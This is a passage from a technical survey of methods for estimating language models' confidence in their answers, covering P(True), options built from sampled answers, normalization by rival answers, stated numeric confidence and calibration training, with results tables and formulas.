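P(True) was clearly better than the average log-probability for Phi-2 and the Qwen models on ARC-Challenge, but on TruthfulQA the summed log-probability was better than P(True) for every model. TinyLlama's 0.36 means it usually scored its wrong answers higher than its right ones. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may choose it and then judge it true. Phalod notes that the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

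The large gains on ARC-Challenge may also be partly due to a poor way of choosing answers. Qwen2.5 7B got 60% of the questions right when its answer was the option with the highest average log-probability, but Hanna and Feng measured 89% for the same model when it answered with letters. Many of the mistakes in Phalod's test were therefore probably easy for the model to recognize as false, unlike the samples near the decision boundary that Kadavath and colleagues describe. The comparison with summed log-probability is also imperfect, because that score applies to answers chosen by summed rather than average log-probability.

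In some tests, P(True) ranked the answers better than the average log-probability but was worse calibrated. A system that abstains on its least certain answers could still benefit from P(True). If Qwen2.5 7B keeps only the more confident half of its ARC-Challenge answers, 36% of them are wrong using the average log-probability, 15% using the summed log-probability and 12% using P(True). If it keeps the most confident 80%, 24% are wrong using the sum and 27% using P(True).

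### The language of the judging prompt

The question, the answer and the judging prompt can each be in a different language. Yeom and colleagues varied the three separately across English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three benchmarks: TriviaQA, a translated MMLU and a new set about the culture of each language's speakers. Each model then judged every answer six times, once with the prompt in each language. The labels "True" and "False" stayed in English because most of the models split the translated labels into several tokens. In French, the first token would have been a single letter for nine of the ten models.

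Calibration was poor, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.27 and 0.37 depending on the benchmark. Changing only the language of the judging prompt shifted the average ECE by up to 0.04 and the AUROC by at most 0.02. French prompts gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese prompts the highest. P(True) changed much more for some individual answers. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 with an English or French judging prompt, but less than 0.001 with a Chinese or Hindi one. A constant lean towards "yes" or "no" in each language couldn't explain both this large change and the small average shifts.

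Asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the judging prompt raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on the two free-form benchmarks, but didn't improve calibration. Human reviewers found that only 61% of a sample of the models' answers were in the requested language.

The grading rule had a larger effect than the judging language. The researchers first had another language model grade the answers to the translated MMLU, but the reviewers found its grading far too lenient. Grading only the chosen option instead lowered average accuracy from 66% to 52%. If the models were overconfident throughout, that change alone would raise their expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 13 points.

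## Can a free-form question be given options made from the model's own answers?

A free-form question has no options to compare, and with P(True) a model judges one answer without seeing alternatives. A researcher can get alternatives by sampling several answers from the model. The model can then see these samples while it judges one of them, or choose among them by letter. The researcher can also have the model score each answer in a separate prompt and then compare the scores.

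### Samples as "brainstormed ideas"

Kadavath and colleagues tried the simplest version in 2022. They sampled five answers from the model at temperature 1, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether a particular one of them was true or false. In their example, the question is who the third US president was. The ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct.

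The list lets the model compare Monroe with Jefferson, the right answer. It also shows that Jefferson came up twice, which is a hint even for a model that can't tell which answer is right. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

The list of the model's own answers helped less with Python programs and school maths problems than with short answers. Two correct programs can look quite different, which may make their agreement harder to see. Combining the list with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier scores.

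### Samples as lettered options

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, turn the samples into a lettered question:

1. The model answers with greedy decoding. This is the answer that needs a confidence score.
2. The model writes more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5, eight in the main experiments.
3. A small classifier groups the answers by meaning. For any two texts, it predicts whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Broadly, an answer joins a group unless it contradicts the group's first answer.
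4. The first answer in each group becomes a lettered option, and "None of the above" comes last. The probability of the letter for the greedy answer is its confidence.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and the model's answers are "Canberra", "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". The model then sees (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney and (C) None of the above. Unlike the 2022 list, this one doesn't show how often each answer came up. The researchers also use the raw probability of the letter, without rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to one.

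They compared the method with P(True), with the probability of the answer string, and with scores based only on agreement among the samples. The simplest agreement score is the share of samples that match the answer. If a model has learned a fact, most of its samples should state it, while guesses should vary more. Semantic entropy, a related score, measures how widely the samples are spread over the groups. It is 0 if all ten samples fall into one group, and 0.80 if they split into groups of seven, two and one.

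The test used seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 9,960 questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 Google search queries from Natural Questions, and summarized 11,334 news articles from XSum. GPT-4.1 graded the replies. The table shows the AUROC of each score, averaged over the seven models.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | XSum |
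|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-string probability | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Best agreement score, eight extra samples | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Lettered options, samples not grouped | 0.90 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Lettered options, samples grouped | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Two extra samples work almost as well as 16, with an average AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.92 compared with 0.93. The best agreement score reached only 0.88 with 16 samples. Generating the samples takes most of the computation, since reading the letter probabilities requires only one more token.

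The Brier score was also better than with P(True), falling from 0.16 to 0.09 on TriviaQA and from 0.22 to 0.17 on Natural Questions. Cao and colleagues present this as better calibration, but the Brier score also rewards better ranking, and they don't report ECE. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were base versions, so the results may not carry over to chatbots, which often put nearly all the probability on one letter.

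The greedy answer is always option (A) unless the researcher changes the order, because grouping starts with it. Reversing the order lowered AUROC by at most 0.024. But a model that favours (A) would raise all its scores together, which would affect calibration though barely change AUROC.

### Dividing by the scores of rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, put each rival answer in a separate prompt. They argue that a model shown all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its confidences add up to 100%, which hides contradictions that separate prompts would reveal.

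Their method, DINCO, first has the model generate rivals to its answer. It uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable strings at each step and so finds distinct answers more efficiently than random sampling. If the model's interface doesn't allow this, they ask the model to list alternatives. The normalized score of an answer *a* with rivals *d* is

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{P_{\text{True}}(a)}{\max\left(1,\; P_{\text{True}}(a) + \sum_{d} w_d\, P_{\text{True}}(d)\right)}.$$

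The weight *w_d* is near 1 for a rival that contradicts the answer and doesn't repeat another rival, and near 0 for a rewording of the answer.

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 whatever answer it judges. Asked when an actor was born, it answers 1980 and generates 1985 and 1990 as alternatives. The raw score for 1980 is 0.9. The normalized score divides this by the total for all three answers, which gives 0.9 / 2.7, or 0.33. If the model had given the alternatives only 0.05 each, the total would have been 1 and the score would have stayed at 0.9.

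The maximum in the formula matters when all the scores are low. If the three years score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is 0.20. Dividing by that total would raise the score of 1980 from 0.10 to 0.50, so the formula divides by 1 instead.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin base the division on what they call suggestibility, the tendency of a model with little knowledge of a topic to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. They assume that this inflates the scores of related claims by the same factor, so they can infer the factor from the sum of the scores. To test this, they had Qwen3 8B judge ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As they predicted, the average sum was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly, although some of those questions had sums near zero.

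The full method averages the normalized score with the share of sampled answers that agree. Each pair of numbers in the table is the ECE followed by the AUROC. The small models answered questions from TriviaQA, and the two large models answered questions from SimpleQA.

| Model | P(True) | Agreement, ten samples | Normalized P(True) | Normalized and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24, 0.82 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.17, 0.85 | 0.10, 0.88 |
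| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.07, 0.81 | 0.17, 0.85 | 0.04, 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.71 | 0.22, 0.79 | 0.12, 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.22, 0.75 | 0.16, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41, 0.62 | 0.17, 0.75 | 0.11, 0.66 | 0.09, 0.76 |

Normalization improved both measures for every model, but it didn't always beat scores that take less compute. The probability of the answer string had an AUROC of 0.80 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly higher than the combined method.

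Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use a simpler normalization, with no weights and no agreement score:

$$S(a) = \frac{P_{\text{True}}(a)^{1/\tau}}{P_{\text{True}}(a)^{1/\tau} + \sum_{d} P_{\text{True}}(d)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Here *τ* is a temperature chosen for each model. This formula comes from the paper's appendix. The main text uses *e* to the power of P(True)/*τ* instead, but at *τ* = 0.7 with four rivals, that version's scores could never exceed 0.51, whereas the published scores span the whole range from 0 to 1. In the appendix formula, five equal scores always give 0.2, even if all five are 0.01, because it has no minimum total.

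On 2,000 questions, normalization cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.16 to 0.07 and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.69. But three quarters of these questions were multiple-choice, with the supplied options serving as the competing answers. When the researchers replaced one of the three multiple-choice sets with free-form questions, the normalized score had an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the model's stated confidence. Much of the benefit may therefore come from good distractors, which a user wouldn't supply.

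The best temperature ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 across four models. At *τ* = 0.7, the best value for Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.23 instead of 0.12. Finding the best value requires questions with known answers, although Hedna and colleagues describe their method as needing no labels. For Qwen 2.5 3B, normalization was slightly worse than stated confidence at every temperature they tried.

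### When every sample is wrong

Options made from a model's samples contain the right answer only if the model produces it at least once. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. All ten were right on 48.2% of the questions, and none was right on 36.5%. The most common answer was wrong on 893 questions, and on 729 of these (82%) no sample was right. For a small model, options made this way therefore usually lack the right answer when the model's most common answer is wrong, which is when a warning is needed.

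When every sampled answer is wrong, letter probabilities give only the relative weight of the wrong answers, as they did for the obscure treaty. Cao and colleagues include "None of the above" as a safeguard, but many models choose it too rarely, especially when the other options are plausible. The researchers don't report separate results for questions on which every sample was wrong, so their AUROC may hide weak performance on them.

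If the wrong samples differ, the model has several options and may spread its probability over them. If they all give the same wrong answer, the only options are that answer and "None of the above", so the question is close to an ordinary P(True) question and sampling adds nothing. DINCO has an advantage in this case because beam search can supply other answers even when random samples would all be the same.

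Normalization has a similar problem. When the scores of mutually exclusive answers total more than 1, dividing by the total makes them add up to exactly 1, as if one of the answers had to be right. If 1980, 1985 and 1990 are all wrong, each still gets 0.33. This is much better than 0.9, but the score depends on how many rival answers the researcher includes, and with nine rivals it would be 0.10.

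### Grouping errors and cost

In the table of lettered options, the average AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when equivalent answers were not grouped. If all nine answers are "Canberra" and each becomes a separate option, even a model that is sure of the answer may give each letter a probability of only about 0.11. Grouping errors thus lower confidence most on the questions where the samples agree most.

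Cao and colleagues also tried grouping answers with K-means, which divides items into a fixed number of clusters. With two clusters, it can separate answers that mean the same thing. The AUROC of Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA fell from 0.94 to about 0.87, below the 0.89 of P(True). Using larger versions of the usual classifier made almost no difference.

Duplicates harm DINCO in a similar way. Without the weights that discount rewordings, the ECE of normalized P(True) for Qwen3 8B was 0.36, worse than the 0.24 before normalization.

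Questions with several right answers cause problems even if the grouping is perfect. Cao and colleagues prompt the model for the one correct answer, so acetaminophen and ibuprofen would have to share the probability for a question about headache drugs. Normalization would also cut both scores to about a half, unless the classifier labels the two answers as not contradicting each other. Wang and colleagues avoid this split by summing probabilities for such questions. Their method also doesn't require grouping the samples first, because a sum is the same however its terms are grouped.

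These methods take more computation than a single check. Hedna and colleagues' normalization takes six runs per question, one to produce the answer and five to judge the answer and its four rivals. DINCO takes about ten. It chooses the answer with beam search, which can also make the answer worse. In their tests, Llama 3.2 3B was 47% accurate with DINCO and 58% accurate with greedy decoding.

### Does agreement explain the gain?

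Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is itself a sign that its answer may be wrong, but evidence suggests that turning the samples into options adds information beyond how much they agree. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, every sample-based method used the same number of samples, and the lettered options ranked answers better than any agreement score. The model could still infer from the number of options whether its samples disagreed, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of agreement from the model's judgment of the answers. Showing the model plausible alternatives that it hadn't sampled would separate the two better.

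Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that raising the number of samples from ten to 100 barely improved the agreement score of Qwen3 8B, which still performed worse than DINCO despite needing 7.6 times as much computation. Among ten candidate answers per question, the one the model was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of 1,000 questions, so generating and judging provide partly different information. This fits their finding that combining normalized P(True) with agreement gave a higher AUROC than either alone for every model in the table.

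Whether normalized P(True) or agreement works better alone depends on the test. Normalized P(True) ranked answers better than agreement for the small models on TriviaQA, but worse for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. Hedna and colleagues also measured a higher AUROC for agreement (0.73) than for normalized P(True) (0.69) with Llama 3.2 3B, though normalized P(True) was better calibrated. Their comparison is imperfect because the answers scored by agreement were more accurate (62% against 58%).

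Some published figures make agreement look far better than this. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but calculates it from the number of correct samples, which requires the answer key. An ordinary agreement score counts only how many samples match each other, so it gives ten identical wrong answers full confidence.

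## How reliable is a confidence the model states as a number or in words?

Asking a model to state how likely its answer is to be right takes a single reply, while sampling several answers and judging them takes many runs. However, the stated number may depend more on which numbers usually follow such a request than on the quality of the answer.

### Training GPT-3 to state a confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the largest GPT-3 to add a confidence, such as "61%", to its answers to arithmetic questions. Nobody knows the true confidence for a single answer, so they used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question as the label. If it got 44% of one type right, they labeled every example of that type 44%, including those it got wrong. The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly additions and subtractions.

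They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers (such as "Name any prime number below 208?"). GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so confidence levels copied from training would be far too low for the latter. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
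|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Answer-string probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Same confidence for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated number was clearly the best on questions with several right answers, although it was still too low. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant and worse than both probabilities.

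The training may have taught the model little more than a set of labels for harder and easier questions. Five first names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom") worked very slightly better as labels than words from "lowest" to "highest". The researchers also suspect that the model writes only percentages that appeared in its training examples.

### Asking chat models for a guess and a probability

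Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, skipped the training and simply asked. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 chat model on free-form questions: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and 817 from TruthfulQA. They compared several requests:

- One guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct.
- Two or four guesses, each with its own probability. The most probable guess counts as the answer.
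- One guess, then a second message that asks for the probability.
- One guess and a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

To score the phrases, they turned each one into a number, using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy on other questions where it chose that phrase. The table gives the ECE for two of the models. (The paper's definition leaves open whether they squared the gaps, so the values are safest to compare with each other.)

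| Request | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, TriviaQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
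| Phrase, fitted values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Asking for four guesses removed about three quarters of the error on SciQ and less than half on TruthfulQA. It made little difference on TriviaQA, where the error was already small. A model that lists alternatives usually gives them some of the probability, so a guess that would get 0.9 on its own might get 0.6, with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 going to the other three. Tian and colleagues, like Chhikara, compare this to psychological research on considering alternatives.

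Asking for four guesses instead of one mainly lowers the stated confidence. To check whether the scores also rank right answers above wrong ones, the researchers measured accuracy on the model's most confident answers, then on a growing share of all its answers. On this measure, where 1 is best, GPT-4 scored 0.84 on SciQ with one guess and 0.82 with four, and 0.62 on TruthfulQA with either. A temperature correction fitted on a fifth of the questions also cut GPT-4's calibration error with one guess on SciQ from 0.20 to 0.08. Asking for four guesses therefore has roughly the same effect as this correction, without needing questions with known answers.

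Phrases such as "likely" were the best calibrated on the two harder question sets when the researchers fitted a probability to each phrase. When the probabilities came from the survey instead, the phrases were worse calibrated than the four-guess method. The probability people associate with "likely" doesn't match how often the models are right when they use the word.

Splitting the request over two messages made GPT-3.5's calibration worse. With one guess, its expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ rose from 0.23 to 0.34, although the model's own answer was in its context in both cases.

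### Overconfidence and round numbers

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4, on questions about common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. Their plain prompt was "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer", with a note that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. The stated numbers were mostly between 80% and 100% and usually multiples of five. When answers to GSM8K maths problems were grouped by stated confidence, accuracy was much lower than confidence in every group.

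They tried four other prompts: reasoning first, judging the answer in a fresh chat, giving several guesses, and giving a confidence for each step of the reasoning. For the last one, they multiplied the confidences of the steps,

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i.$$

Multiplying the confidence stated for each step gives 77% for five steps at 95% and 60% for ten. This counters overconfidence, but it also penalizes a solution for having many steps, even if they are all easy.

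Suitable prompts could lower the expected calibration error (ECE) a good deal, but they didn't reliably help separate right answers from wrong ones, and no prompt was best on every task. The gains from prompting were also smaller for more capable models.

### The same few numbers in newer models

Recent models still write only a few different numbers. Dai and Wang asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 GSM8K problems and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The table shows the number each model gave most often, how often the model gave that number, how accurate those answers were, and the ECE on each set. The accuracies are averages of the three sets.

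| Model | Most common number | Share of replies | Right when it gave this number | ECE, MMLU | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
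| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common ones covered at least 78% of its replies. The most common number also barely depended on the task. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 for 41% of its answers on MMLU, 43% on GSM8K and 42% on TruthfulQA, although its accuracy on these was 85%, 78% and 74%, respectively.

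These figures are reliable enough to show the pattern but not small differences. The paper gives GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU as 0.07 in one place and 0.082 in another. The GSM8K accuracies (78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro) are also surprisingly low for school maths problems, so some replies may have been graded or parsed wrongly.

The errors are much larger on hard factual questions without answer options, such as SimpleQA in Wu and colleagues' tests, where accuracy is far below a stated confidence such as 95%.

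Small models vary their stated confidence even less. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, of which 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. In Cacioli's earlier tests, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

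### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also varied the scale. They converted each reply to a value between 0 and 1 with

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l},$$

where *c* is the stated number and *l* and *u* are the ends of the scale. They compared the scales mainly by the M-ratio, a measure from psychology. It compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well the model does the task itself, and a value of 1 means that the confidence loses no information.

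Among confidence scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the 0 to 20 scale gave all seven models their highest M-ratio. Compared with the usual 0 to 100 scale, it raised the M-ratio by between 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (0.92 to 0.95) and 0.08 for Llama 3 8B (0.71 to 0.79). For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gain stayed at 0.03 when the researchers raised the temperature, reversed the labels at the two ends of the scale or told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster.

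The 0 to 20 scale also lowered the ECE, but the drop seems to come mostly from how ECE groups the answers. With ten groups covering equal ranges of confidence, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054. With groups containing equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal ranges and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal numbers.

The M-ratio may have a similar problem. Dai and Wang count a reply as high confidence if its converted value is above 0.9 or, in a second version, above 0.95. Ten numbers on the 0 to 100 scale convert to values above 0.9, but only 19 and 20 do on the 0 to 20 scale, so the scale changes which replies count as confident. AUROC has no such threshold and would be a better test of whether the 0 to 20 scale helps.

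Unusual scales were clearly harmful. When the prompt said that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the M-ratio of GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and that of Qwen3 30B from 0.62 to 0.43. On this scale, 80 means 0.50 rather than 0.80, so the models should have used the whole range from 60 to 100, but the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered only about three points, or 7% of the range.

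On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the replies were clearly outside the range. Between 58% and 68% were multiples of five, although only seven of the 36 allowed numbers are. Dai and Wang suggest that the models write numbers that were frequent in their training text. For two open models, they found that multiples of five held over 92% of the probability among the five most likely tokens at the start of the number. This fits their explanation, but they didn't count the numbers in any training text.

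### Weighting the numbers by their probability

A model that writes "95" may have given other numbers a substantial probability. A researcher with access to the token probabilities can use all of them by calculating the expected value

$$\bar{c} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \cdot \frac{i}{N},$$

where *N* is the top of the scale and *q_i* is the probability of the number *i*, rescaled so that the numbers on the scale sum to one. The table shows two questions with invented probabilities. The model's likeliest number is 95 in both cases.

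| Question | Probabilities of the numbers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95: 0.50, 90: 0.20, 100: 0.15, 85: 0.10, 80: 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Second | 95: 0.45, 60: 0.25, 50: 0.20, 100: 0.10 | 0.78 |

In 2022, Lin and colleagues did this with the five most likely tokens, giving GPT-3 solved examples in the prompt instead of training it. With 50 examples, the result was almost as well calibrated as the trained model's stated confidence.

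Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, revived the idea for newer models. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Weighting the digits by their token probabilities gave the best result of the methods they compared and required no extra runs. It raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as a system discards its least confident answers, by 2.3 points over the plain stated number.

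Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that repeated confidence values can distort this measure. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 95 and gets 90% of them right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 80 and gets half of them right. A program can keep all the answers, with 70% accuracy, or only the first 50, with 90%. A straight line between these two points gives 80% accuracy when a quarter of the answers are discarded, but discarding 25 of the tied answers at random would give about 77%. Agreement among sampled answers ranked best or worst among the methods depending on whether the curve used straight lines or steps. The researchers recommend steps.

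The expected value has a mathematical advantage over a number sampled from the same probabilities. If *C* is the sampled number and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C - z)^2\big] = (\bar{c} - z)^2 + \text{Var}(C).$$

The Brier score of the expected value is therefore never worse on average than that of a sampled number, and it is better whenever the model spreads its probability over several numbers. It can be worse than the score of the single most likely number, which is what a model writes at temperature 0.

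Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can't correct a model that puts nearly all the probability between 90 and 100, since the average will be high too. It also requires token probabilities, which aren't needed to read a stated number. Some tokenizers split numbers into digits, so a first token of "1" could begin 10, 15 or 100, and the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of successive digits to get the probability of each number.

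### Several estimates in one reply

A prompt can also ask the model to write out a spread of probabilities. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models either for one probability or for five candidate probabilities with weights that sum to one, and then took the weighted average. All five probabilities are for the same claim, unlike in Tian and colleagues' method, which asks for several answers. The claims were hypotheses about everyday scenes, which the models judged before and after reading a new sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely.

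Jhang tested 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all of them, asking for five estimates reduced the share of replies at the extremes of the scale, by 7 to 39 percentage points. But it usually made the models respond less to an added sentence of new information. That sentence moved the probabilities by 16 to 29 points in the expected direction, and asking for five estimates changed this movement by between −13.7 and +0.5 points.

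The dataset records only whether a sentence should raise or lower the probability, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme numbers are better calibrated. It also doesn't test a model's confidence in its own answers.

### Does the number depend on the answer?

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence changes when it should, using ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence and P(True), on 11 models and four sets of free-form questions. To measure robustness to prompt wording, they gave a model several prompts with the same meaning, kept the cases where it gave the same answer, and subtracted the average standard deviation of the confidence from 1. They also measured whether confidence stayed the same across rewordings of an answer and whether it changed across answers with different meanings.

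Most of the methods passed the first two tests, but their scores differed little between answers with different meanings. A model that usually writes 95 easily passes the first two tests, because a constant number is perfectly robust.

Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that confidence can do well on the usual metrics without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. They gave each simulated question a chance *p* of getting a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used *p* as the confidence of every answer to that question. The ECE was 0.01, the AUROC 0.83 and the Brier score 0.17 (the exact values are 0, 5/6 and 1/6). The AUROC was high because easy questions had higher confidence than hard ones. A high AUROC over many questions can therefore mean only that a model recognizes difficult questions.

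These results suggest that rewording a request matters less than changing what the reply has to contain. Changing the persona in Dai and Wang's study hardly affected GPT-5.2's M-ratio, while asking for four guesses or using a scale that started at 60 had large effects.

### Reasoning before the number

Writing out reasoning first has done little to improve stated confidence. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain its thinking before it answered, then asked for a probability in a second message. GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ was 0.32 with the explanation and 0.34 without it, and they found no noticeable improvement on any dataset. In Jhang's test of two OpenAI models, reasoning reduced the probability on the extreme ends of the scale from 13% to 9% for one model and from 18% to 11% for the other, but the average stated probability fell by only about two points.

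Question format doesn't seem to change stated confidence much, although the evidence is indirect because Dai and Wang changed the prompt along with the format. They asked for step-by-step solutions on GSM8K, which has no answer options, but for only an answer and a confidence number on the two multiple-choice sets. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 about as often on GSM8K as on the other two. Some of the models may also have reasoned privately before every reply, which would hide any effect of the step-by-step instruction.

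Training a model to reason at length doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidence was usually high even when the answer was wrong.

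Developers can train the confidence with reinforcement learning, for instance with the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p*, so an honest number pays best. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept using a few high values.

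They explain this with the size of the training signal. Let *π_i* be the probability that the model states the number *i*, *u_i* the average reward for that number, and *J* the average reward over all the numbers. The gradient that adjusts the score of number *i* is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where *η_i* is the score from which the softmax calculates *π_i*. Suppose that an answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states 0.95 in 97% of its replies, 0.90 in 2% and 0.30 in 1%. The right number, 0.30, has by far the best average reward, but its gradient is only 0.004. It would be 0.087, about 20 times larger, if the model stated the three numbers equally often.

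The trained model's confidence also tracked difficulty poorly. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. If both figures are percentage points, confidence minus accuracy was 29.4 points higher on MinervaMath, so average confidence must have been at least 14.7 points away from accuracy on one of the tests.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidences. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of its own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 that are right. If 30 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6 over the 50 answers. They then choose equal numbers of examples for every target value. Adding this step before each of five reinforcement learning methods improved both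 calibration and AUROC over 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

### Do the gains from training survive a change of format?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three small models on HotpotQA, whose free-form questions usually take several steps to answer. Their loss is the Brier score averaged over the probabilities of all the numbers the model could state. By the same arithmetic as for the expected value, it equals

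$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2 = (z - \bar{c})^2 + \text{Var}(C).$$

The variance term rewards a model for putting all its probability on one number, so this training discourages the spread that weighting the digits relies on. The table shows the ECE of the stated number before and after training.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used for training) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
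| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
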